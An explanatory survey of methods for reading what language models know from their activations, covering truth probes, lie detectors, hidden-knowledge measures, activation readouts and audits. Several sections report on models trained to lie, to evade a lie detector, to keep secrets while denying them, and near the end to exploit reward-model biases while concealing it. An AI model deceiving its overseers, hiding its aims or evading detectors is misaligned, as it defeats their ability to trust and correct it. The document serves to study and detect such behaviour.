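The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC, scored against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The best method, a supervised probe on pairs of texts like those used in CCS, recovered 89 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap.

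Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did almost as well on Alice's questions as at the best layer. A tester can apply this rule without knowing the correct answers to Bob's questions.

CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap in the harder test, but only 15 per cent when the researchers trained it on all the prompts, including Bob's. Someone without labels would want to train it that way. However, a CCS probe that worked well for Alice rarely switched to predicting Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues suggest that a supervised method with this tendency might work better than either CCS or the supervised methods they tested.

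This is good evidence that a model can carry the right answer in its activations while giving a wrong one. It doesn't settle the human simulator problem, because the probes only had to distinguish the truth from the model's own output, and the labels didn't include people's mistaken beliefs. The results also depended on wording. For one model, Mistral 7B, the average share recovered across all methods fell from 63 to 41 per cent when the prompts used a mixture of phrasings.

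The same researchers tried to detect unreliable answers without working out the right ones. They recorded the usual pattern of probe scores across layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) found that how well such methods worked depended heavily on the model. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC was 0.91 for a Mistral model and 0.49, about the same as guessing, for a Meta model.

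### Whether the probe did the learning

With enough training examples, a flexible probe can learn an answer that the model never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify parts of speech. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these labels. The model can't have learned random labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

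| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with a hidden layer can learn nearly any labelling, so its score is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. A tester could run a similar check for birthplaces by assigning each musician a random city, training a probe on some sentences about each musician, and testing it on other sentences about the same musicians. If a probe learned the random cities as easily as the real ones, success with Trieste would be poor evidence that the model held the fact.

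*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports the use of controls but criticises control tasks that give each word a fixed random label, because such labels do not resemble language. "Love", for instance, can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the task rewards pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a description of the labels can be when the activations are available, and its results depend less on how the probe is tuned.

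Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

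Testing a truth probe on a new topic helps guard against memorisation, since a memorised list of Libyan cities doesn't help with questions about animals. But a probe can pass both this test and the control task by detecting a feature of the activations that is only correlated with truth.

### Sentences with "not"

Negation can reveal such a feature. On negated scientific facts, the LLaMA probes of Levinstein and Herrmann were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe that detected how closely "the earth" and "the sun" go together in a sentence about orbits would make this mistake, since it would also rate "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent.

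Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that truth and probable wording are easily confused. In the largest Llama 2 model, the truth of simple statements about cities correlated at 0.85 with their probability as text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, since "France" is the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained only on the simple statements has no way to tell truth from probability. Training on both versions improved the probes, mostly on other negated statements.

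In the two larger Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were over 95 per cent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary, so word associations are unlikely to explain the result. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate probable from improbable text. These probes did worse than chance on data where true statements were less probable than false ones.

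Whether a probe generalises to negated facts also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated facts, so they usually ranked false statements above true ones. Probes trained on the same facts in the middle layers generalised well to the negated ones. The use of early layers can't fully explain the LLaMA failures, because those probes used some of the model's last layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that transfer to negated sentences depends more on the model than on the type of probe, though it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

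Negation therefore seems to be a problem for particular models, layers and training sets, not for probes in general. It is harder to rule out that the probes detect what people commonly believe rather than what is true, because Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even a perfectly accurate probe may detect something that has no effect on the model's answers. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, both positive for true statements and negative for false ones, and the later layers use only the second. A probe on the first number would always be right, but changing that number would not change the model's answers.

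Researchers test for use by changing the activations h along the probe's direction and letting the model continue. They can shift the activations or erase the direction from them:

shifted: h′ = h + θ

erased: h′ = h − (u · h)u

Here θ is the probe's direction, scaled so that adding it gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one, and u is the same direction with a length of 1. If the model uses the direction, shifting should make it treat false statements as true, and erasing should make it worse at telling true statements from false ones. Erasing can also have no effect if the model has the same information in another direction. An edit that changes the answers may have disrupted the model in some other way, so researchers should compare it with edits of the same size in random directions.

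Marks and Tegmark ran the shifting test on statements about Spanish words. The prompt contained two examples labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement for the model to label. For false statements, they measured the effect of the shift like this:

effect = (D after shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

D is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over the statements. Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a gap of 1.2. If the shift raises D for false statements to 0.42, an increase of 1.02, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2, or 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the shift made the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter model, using directions learned from statements about cities and their negations.

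| How the direction was found | False made to look true | True made to look false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The three probes had nearly the same accuracy on the Spanish statements, but shifting activations along their directions had very different effects. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. The results also support the idea that the model represents truth in a general way, since a direction found using statements about cities changed its judgements of the Spanish statements.

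The direction that separated probable from improbable text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 with the difference-in-means method, although that probe was poor at identifying true statements in general. This is hard to explain, but it may be because true statements in the Spanish data were also the probable ones, with a correlation of 0.95 in the largest model. A successful shift therefore doesn't prove that the direction represents truth. The test also covers only explicit verdicts on a statement in the prompt. A model could use the direction to label "Nora Velinga was born in Trieste" as true or false, but not use it when asked to write her biography.

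*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses interventions to verify and then bring out latent knowledge, but it provides little evidence that the model held the facts. The system is given the correct answer, looks for directions that make that answer more probable, adds them to the activations and counts a success if the model then gives the answer. If a wrong answer were entered as the correct one, the system would find directions that favour it. The paper's reported average accuracies, 84.7 per cent for its own method and 78.5 for CCS, also do not match its main table, where the results average about 83.4 and 74.0.

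### Probes as lie detectors

Much recent work uses truth probes to detect when a model is lying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, including definitions, logic, ethics and facts within fiction. They failed when a model lied to please the user, or when the situation reversed which answer was expected. Erasing directions showed that some carried truth across all subjects and others only within one or a few. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot made its activations for lies told to please the user less similar to those for other kinds of falsehood.

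Probes can also fail when a model plays a role. A model speaking as a conspiracy theorist, for example, makes false statements that the character believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 such responses from three models and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character, so that detecting the character did not help tell the answers apart. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) had already found that truth directions change with context.

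In the widest test, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. Two were activation probes, one was a classifier based on output probabilities, and one was a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to lie, after checking in their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Most earlier test models did not meet this standard, according to the paper. Both activation probes and the output classifier did much worse on the trained liars. The judge still averaged 82 per cent across lies and honest answers, partly because the check favoured models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't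 support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

A model may still hold information that a probe fails to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained only on cases where models complied honestly had an AUROC near 0 when the models deceived. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive cases reached 1.000 at the same layer, even for a model that gave a false answer in every case tested. Training on both requires labelled examples of a model's lies, which a tester who suspects a new model usually doesn't have. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that reducing the activations to a few directions associated with different personas before training helped probes for deception and flattery work on new datasets.

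Some deception contains no false statement, so a probe that detects falsehood would not flag it. A model asked where Velinga was born could answer, "She grew up among Vienna's musicians", which might be true and still leave the wrong impression. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive in this way.

Developers could also train a model to defeat the probe, deliberately or by accident. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for detecting knowledge that a model won't reveal, and includes a model deliberately trained to evade it. The paper recommends using the method alongside other checks in an audit.

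## Measuring what a model encodes against what it says

If a probe marks "Nora Velinga was born in Trieste" as true, the model's output probabilities might favour Trieste just as clearly, so the probe's result alone doesn't show that the model holds anything its outputs leave out. To compare what the activations encode with what the outputs express, a tester has to measure both on the same scale. Gekhman and colleagues proposed such a scale in *Inside-Out*, the study with the Volvo bus example.

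### Knowledge as a share of pairs

The measure starts with a question and a set of plausible answers, some right and some wrong. A scorer, which is any procedure that uses the model to give each answer a number, ranks them. The model's knowledge of the question, K, is the share of right-wrong pairs that the scorer puts in the correct order:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

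Suppose the question of where Velinga was born has two right answers and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Output probability | Internal scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Trieste (right) | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| The city of Trieste (right) | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Vienna (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Venice (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Graz (wrong) | 0.01 | 0.10 |

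"Trieste" scores higher than Venice and Graz on output probability, and "the city of Trieste" scores higher than only Graz, so K is 3/6, or 0.5. On the internal scorer, "Trieste" scores higher than all three wrong answers and "the city of Trieste" scores higher than two, so K is 5/6, or about 0.83. The difference of 0.33, which is 67 per cent of the output-probability K, is hidden knowledge. Neither scorer shows full knowledge, which requires a K of 1. K depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to all of them would not change it.

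The full definition averages K over every wording of the question. It also requires the internal scorer to beat every possible external scorer (one that uses only the model's output probabilities). No experiment can try them all, so any measurement of hidden knowledge depends on how good the chosen external scorers are.

### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more. In the 64 per cent of cases where the model had not produced the correct answer, they added it from the dataset.

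Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged whether each answer meant the same as the dataset's answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of these judgements by hand and estimated the model's accuracy at over 99 per cent. Simple text matching would have missed at least 60 per cent of the right answers because they were worded differently from the dataset's.

The first of three external scorers was the probability of the whole answer, and the second adjusted this for length. The third, P(True), was the probability that the model assigned to a positive verdict when shown a candidate answer and asked whether it was correct. The internal scorer was a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions.

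The probe gave a higher average K than the best external scorer for all three models and all four relations. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, but was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama. An external K of 0.5 and an internal K of 0.7, for example, would give a gap of 40 per cent, which does not mean that 40 per cent of the model's facts are hidden. P(True) was always the best external scorer, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

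The 9 per cent figure given earlier comes from the paper's introduction. It covers questions where the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had never generated it. Counting only those where the model also gave the dataset's answer a probability below 0.01 lowers the figure to 7.2 per cent of questions. The Volvo bus example does not qualify, because the model sampled "Volvo", which the judge accepted. Chance is unlikely to explain many of these cases. On the questions about spouses, the models produced an average of more than 200 different wrong answers per question, so a random scorer would rarely rank the right one first.

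A model may be able to generate an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in that many (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Such answers still have little practical use unless someone supplies them. Average accuracy rose from 21.2 per cent with greedy decoding to 23.7 per cent when the probe chose among the sampled answers. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if the right answer had always been among them.

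### What the scorer could add

The probe is unlikely to have learned the answers themselves. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping facts from its training data, and a fact about one author's books doesn't help answer a question about another author's spouse. They also trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly. Otherwise, it might have learned to detect whether the model knew an answer rather than which of several answers was right.

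The probe could still have learned a shortcut. Its examples of right answers were greedy answers that matched the dataset's wording, while its wrong answers came from more random sampling, so it could have separated them by how probable they were. But it often gave its top rank to answers the model almost never generates, which a probe that relied on probability would rank near the bottom. It is harder to rule out that the probe partly learned to recognise the dataset's usual way of writing names.

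Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) showed in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the form of an answer can reveal a lot about whether it is correct. They had models write conclusions to logical arguments, and compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as length and format. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97, and the probes 0.82 to 0.84. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easier to spot than a wrong name for someone's spouse. Even so, a similar check on the names in *Inside-Out* would make its result more convincing.

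The comparison may also favour the probe because it is trained on thousands of labelled answers and the model is not. Liu, Casper and colleagues tested this with GPT2-XL, an early model, in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023). After they trained the model itself on labelled questions, its outputs were more accurate than a probe on the original model in two of three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points, and less accurate in the third, by 1.7 points. This shows that a probe's lead can partly reflect its extra training, though it doesn't show what the original outputs contained, because the training changed the model's weights.

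### Why probes and outputs disagree

When a probe is right and the output is wrong, it is tempting to say that the model is hiding the answer. Liu and colleagues compared the confidence of both on yes-or-no and two-choice questions, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and found three kinds of disagreement:

- In *confabulation*, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. The output might give Vienna 95 per cent while the probe gives Trieste 55. The probe gets the credit, but it has hardly identified the birthplace.
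- In *heterogeneity*, the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.
- In what earlier researchers called *deception*, both are confident and the probe is right. Liu and colleagues use the word without implying any intention to deceive.

Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. Confident contradictions were common in only one dataset, CREAK, where the probe was also often wrong. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers given 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. Averaging the probe's and the output's probabilities also beat the probe alone in four of six tests, so each had information that the other lacked. Both models are old and small. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per experiment and thought better prompts could change the results considerably, especially on CREAK.

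A badly placed threshold can make a model's answers much less accurate than the information it encodes would allow. Villuri and colleagues asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.89, without any probe. But this difference was above zero for every conclusion, so the model always answered "yes". Fitting a higher threshold on other arguments raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

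In this experiment, most of the supposedly hidden information was already in the output probabilities. The probe's remaining advantage shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 AUROC as the models grew to 8 billion parameters. But a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, including when the score is P(True). The tasks also differ, because the prompt contains the premises of a logical argument, while the model has to retrieve a spouse's name from its weights. A better-worded P(True) question might still narrow the gap, and Gekhman and colleagues did not try to optimise their prompts.

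The activations may also reflect something other than correctness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of wrong answer. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because so many texts link him to that city, or it may invent a birthplace for someone obscure. To separate the two, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. In a Llama model, error-detection methods had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on wrong answers that depended little on the name, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on those driven by strong associations. The model's internal activity when it recalled a false association was much like its activity when it recalled a fact, so a detector could easily miss that "Chicago" is the wrong birthplace.

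*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) improved error detection by probing a model's activations at the answer itself. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal of an error is strongest at "Hartford", not at the end. On trivia questions, reading a Mistral model's activations at the answer raised a probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on outputs. Using the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

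Probes trained on one task rarely outperformed the output probabilities on another. Gekhman and colleagues add that a probe that judges single answers may detect only uncertainty, and that identifying "Vienna" as wrong does not show that the model encodes the right answer, "Trieste". Their own test is stricter because the probe must rank the right answer above wrong ones that are plausible under the same model.

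### Recognising an answer and producing it

Even a perfect ranking shows only that the model can recognise the right answer when someone provides it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compared this with producing the answer. They taught invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right ones. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly.

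The researchers then rewrote the training sentences to give a different answer. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked to check candidate answers, they accepted both the old and the new one. A model trained first on biographies that give Vienna as Velinga's birthplace, and then on versions corrected to Trieste, might name Trieste but confirm either city. So a "yes" to "Was she born in Trieste?" means little unless the tester also asks about Vienna. The pairwise measure includes this check if Vienna is among the candidates.

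Whether recognition counts as knowledge depends on the purpose. A model's ability to recognize Trieste as a person's birthplace is poor evidence that a user could learn the birthplace by asking, because the user would have to suggest Trieste first. Someone who can list every city and use the model to score each one could still recover the birthplace.

### Missing storage or failed recall

Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one wording, so another prompt might have brought out some of the facts that seemed hidden. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues suggest that a fact that seems accessible only through a model's activations may be one that the model can recall in some contexts but not in others.

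The results support this for strong models, which encoded most of the facts tested but failed to answer many stand-alone questions about them. Recall failures accounted for more than 70 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that failed the encoding test fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. Recall failures became more common as the models grew, because a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored.

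The same pattern holds for obscure facts, which Gemini 3 Pro encoded almost as often as well-known ones but recalled less often. It encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3 per cent in the second.

The definitions make some of this gap inevitable. A fact counted as encoded if the model was usually right on either of two tasks that supplied the article's text, but it counted as known only if the model was usually right on each of four stand-alone questions. Two of those questions reversed the subject and the answer, so a model that named Velinga's birthplace every time but could not identify her from a description would be counted as having a "recall failure". The facts also came only from Wikipedia,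 so the high rates of encoding may not apply to people with no article there.

Further training provides separate evidence that models often fail to recall facts they encode. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces the right ones. They removed any test question about a fact that appeared in training and told the models to answer without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one standard set of questions rose from 30 to 46 per cent. After training, the three main models also correctly answered 6 to 13 per cent of the questions they had not answered correctly in any of 128 attempts before training.

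Training had not taught the models these facts, so the weights most likely already held many of them, though the models may also have become better at guessing. Most of the gain came from the models more often giving correct answers that they had rarely given before. The gap between the trained and untrained models narrowed considerably when the researchers drew 256 samples per question. The method did not consistently improve results on SimpleQA, a harder set of questions on which the models had scored 4 to 5 per cent before training.

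### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning can bring out a fact without changing the weights. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, sampling up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, the models found the right answer at least once for more of the questions. The advantage often grew with the number of samples, so reasoning did more than raise the frequency of answers that were already common. Most questions took only one step, and those that needed several did not benefit more from reasoning.

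Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 on another. Writing the sentence once helped less, and very long repetitions eventually made the results worse.

The content of the reasoning mattered too. The model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but it answered correctly after listing the kings in order. The researchers extracted related facts like these from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. Recalling Velinga's teachers and first concerts might similarly help the model retrieve "Trieste",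 even if none of those facts implies it.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models do not reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. Even with reasoning switched on, the strongest models in Calderon and colleagues' tests failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent of the facts.

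Reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 71.1 per cent of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, and 32.2 per cent when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller difference when they compared attempts at the same question.

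## Translating internal states into words to find withheld facts

The tests described so far all start from a question, and most also need candidate answers. A probe can rate "Nora Velinga was born in Trieste" as true, but someone has to think of Trieste first. An auditor who suspects that a model is concealing something may not even know the topic. Several methods therefore turn activations into words, which the auditor can read without having chosen a question.

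### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The simplest of these methods is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It needs no training. After its last layer, a model multiplies the vector by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same to the vector h(ℓ) from an earlier layer:

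probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

Here norm rescales the vector, as the model does before producing its output, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. This turns one activation into a ranked list of tokens. Geva and colleagues used this kind of conversion to see which attributes a model had retrieved by the end of a subject's name. Suppose a 40-layer model declines to say where Velinga was born. If "Trieste" ranks first at layer 25 and "Sorry" ranks first at layer 40, the model probably retrieved the city and then suppressed it.

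A method similar to the logit lens compares the activation with the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. This can produce words for what the model is processing at that point, whereas the logit lens tends to produce words that might come next.

The logit lens assumes that middle layers encode words much as the last layer does, which isn't always true. The Jacobian lens drops this assumption. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number later in the model changes when each number in the middle layer changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in a text gives a way to convert the middle layer's activations into a form the output step can turn into words. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into clusters, fit a Jacobian to each and largely discard the clusters that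 give poor results. They report that this version better reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as the "Texas" that leads from Dallas to Austin, though they call the work preliminary.

### Splitting activations into labelled features

A ranked list of tokens is a crude description of a vector that may encode a topic, a tone and a plan all at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these. It is a small network that receives an activation h, rewrites it as a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the list. In its standard form:

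f = ReLU(A h + a)

ĥ = B f + b

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts A, B, a and b on a large collection of activations. The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction ĥ, and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Each feature still in use after training tends to respond to one recognisable thing.

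The features are unlabeled at first. Researchers or a language model label each one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. An autoencoder can have millions of features, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an automated system for writing labels at that scale and scoring their quality. For the activations at Velinga's name, an auditor might then see the labels "string instruments" and "Adriatic ports".

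An auditor also has to decide which of the active features matter. One method multiplies a feature's average strength in the prompt by the logarithm of one over its frequency in ordinary text. With natural logarithms, a feature for Adriatic ports that has an average strength of 0.5 and is active on one token in a thousand scores 0.5 × 6.9, or about 3.5. A feature for common punctuation that has an average strength of 2 and is active on half of all tokens scores 1.4.

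The main drawback is that the autoencoder has a fixed list of features. If it never learned a feature for Trieste, no combination of the others will identify the city, and it is hard to predict which features will be missing.

### Models that describe activations in sentences

A language model can describe an internal state without being limited to a fixed list of descriptions. Patchscopes takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it in place of a token in another prompt, written to make the model describe the activation. This needs no extra training, but models aren't very good at describing activations this way.

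LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations in words. Each training example consists of activations, a question about them and the correct answer. The researchers know the answer because they wrote an instruction into the conversation that produced the activations. In one example, the user had asked for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the question was how the assistant engages the user. An activation oracle is a model of this type that first learns to reproduce text from activations.

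These models can only learn from activations whose content researchers can establish in some other way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together:

1. The target model processes some text, and the researchers record one activation, h.
2. A *verbaliser*, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives h in place of a token and writes a description of up to a few hundred tokens.
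3. A *reconstructor*, a copy of the target model's lower layers, reads only the description and produces an activation, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to make ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when the reconstructor gets closer.

The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

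This procedure does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. They are readable mainly because the researchers first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. In early experiments without this step, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

### Three kinds of secret

Researchers need models whose secrets they already know to test whether such readouts uncover secrets. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes three families of these models, all trained to use a piece of information and to deny having it.

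- **A secret word.** Versions of Gemma 2 9B give hints about a word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without ever stating it. The word appears nowhere in their training conversations, so the models had to infer it from the hints, much as GPT-3.5 inferred the identity of City 50337.
- **A hidden instruction.** A version of Llama 3.3 70B receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The instruction might be to answer in the style of a telegram. The model obeys without revealing it. This secret comes from the prompt, whereas the other two are in the weights.
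- **The user's gender.** Versions of Gemma 2 9B give advice that suits either a woman or a man, for instance on how much iron to eat, but claim to know nothing about the user's gender.

The researchers tested the models on tasks that required knowing their secrets, and confirmed that the models had learned them. The models did about as well as a model that had not been trained on the secret but was given it in the prompt.

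A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one prompt, the reply and the output of one method. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 graded how close the best of the five came to the instruction in meaning. Some prompts were ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, and others asked for the secret directly. The table shows percentages of correct guesses for the word and the gender, and similarity scores out of 100 for the instruction. Guessing the gender at random would give 50.

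| Information added to the prompt and reply | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 1 | 24 | 13 | 52 | 50 |
| Logit lens tokens | 84 | 4 | 19 | 21 | 68 | 66 |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 85 | 3 | 49 | 52 | 56 | 58 |
| Labels of autoencoder features | 62 | 1 | 20 | 26 | 85 | 87 |
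| Tokens most similar to autoencoder features | 85 | 3 | 35 | 42 | 58 | 61 |
| Model continues a reply the auditor began | – | 4 | – | 96 | – | 95 |
| Model writes the user's side of the conversation | – | 7 | – | 97 | – | 98 |

On ordinary prompts, three of the four methods that used activations doubled the auditor's success with the secret word. A control shows that the improvement came from the secret rather than from the auditor's own associations. When the researchers took the same information from the original Gemma model, success with the word fell from 42 per cent to between 9 and 30 per cent, because irrelevant tokens misled the auditor. No method was best throughout. Feature labels worked well for gender, which is a broad concept, while the token lists sometimes contained words for both genders.

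Methods that use only the model's text did best on direct questions in all three families. One explanation is that training taught the assistant to keep secrets, and the model does this less when it writes as someone else. Even these methods seldom revealed the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English token. Adding noise to the activations or sampling more randomly made little difference.

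The activation methods almost never found the word after a direct question, because a model can refuse to say the word without retrieving it. The word is then still in the weights, but not in the activations for that prompt. An auditor looking for Velinga's birthplace might therefore learn more from the model's activations while it plans a tour of her childhood homes than while it refuses to say where she was born.

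The results also depended on how the researchers trained the secret-keeping models. In an earlier version, they trained the word and gender models only on data about the secrets. This biased the activations towards the secret word even when it was irrelevant, and made the activation methods look unrealistically effective. The figures above come from models trained on ten times as much unrelated conversation as data about the secrets.

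Even these secrets may be unusually easy to find, since each came from a single round of extra training. Secrets that arise over long commercial training could be spread more widely through the model. The Chinese models that Casademunt and colleagues studied are closer to that situation, because their developers did not make them to test auditors.

### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

An auditor usually has less to go on than knowing that a model is hiding a secret word. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set a more open task in 2025, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and the biases of reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training and sometimes favour answers for bad reasons. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 such biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and answers lower when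 they recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Noticing that the model adds chocolate to recipes is not enough for an auditor to succeed. It has to discover that the model has learned about known errors in reward models and is exploiting them.

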